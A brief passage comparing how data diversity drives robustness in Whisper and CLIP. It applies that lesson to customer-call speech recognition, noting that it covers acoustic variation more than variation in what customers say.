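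Data plays a closely similar role in speech and in CLIP, since Whisper's advantage over models trained on audiobooks also seems to come mostly from the variety of its sources. For a company with customer calls, the lesson from images applies to differences in microphones, phone lines and background noise, but much less to differences in what customers say.
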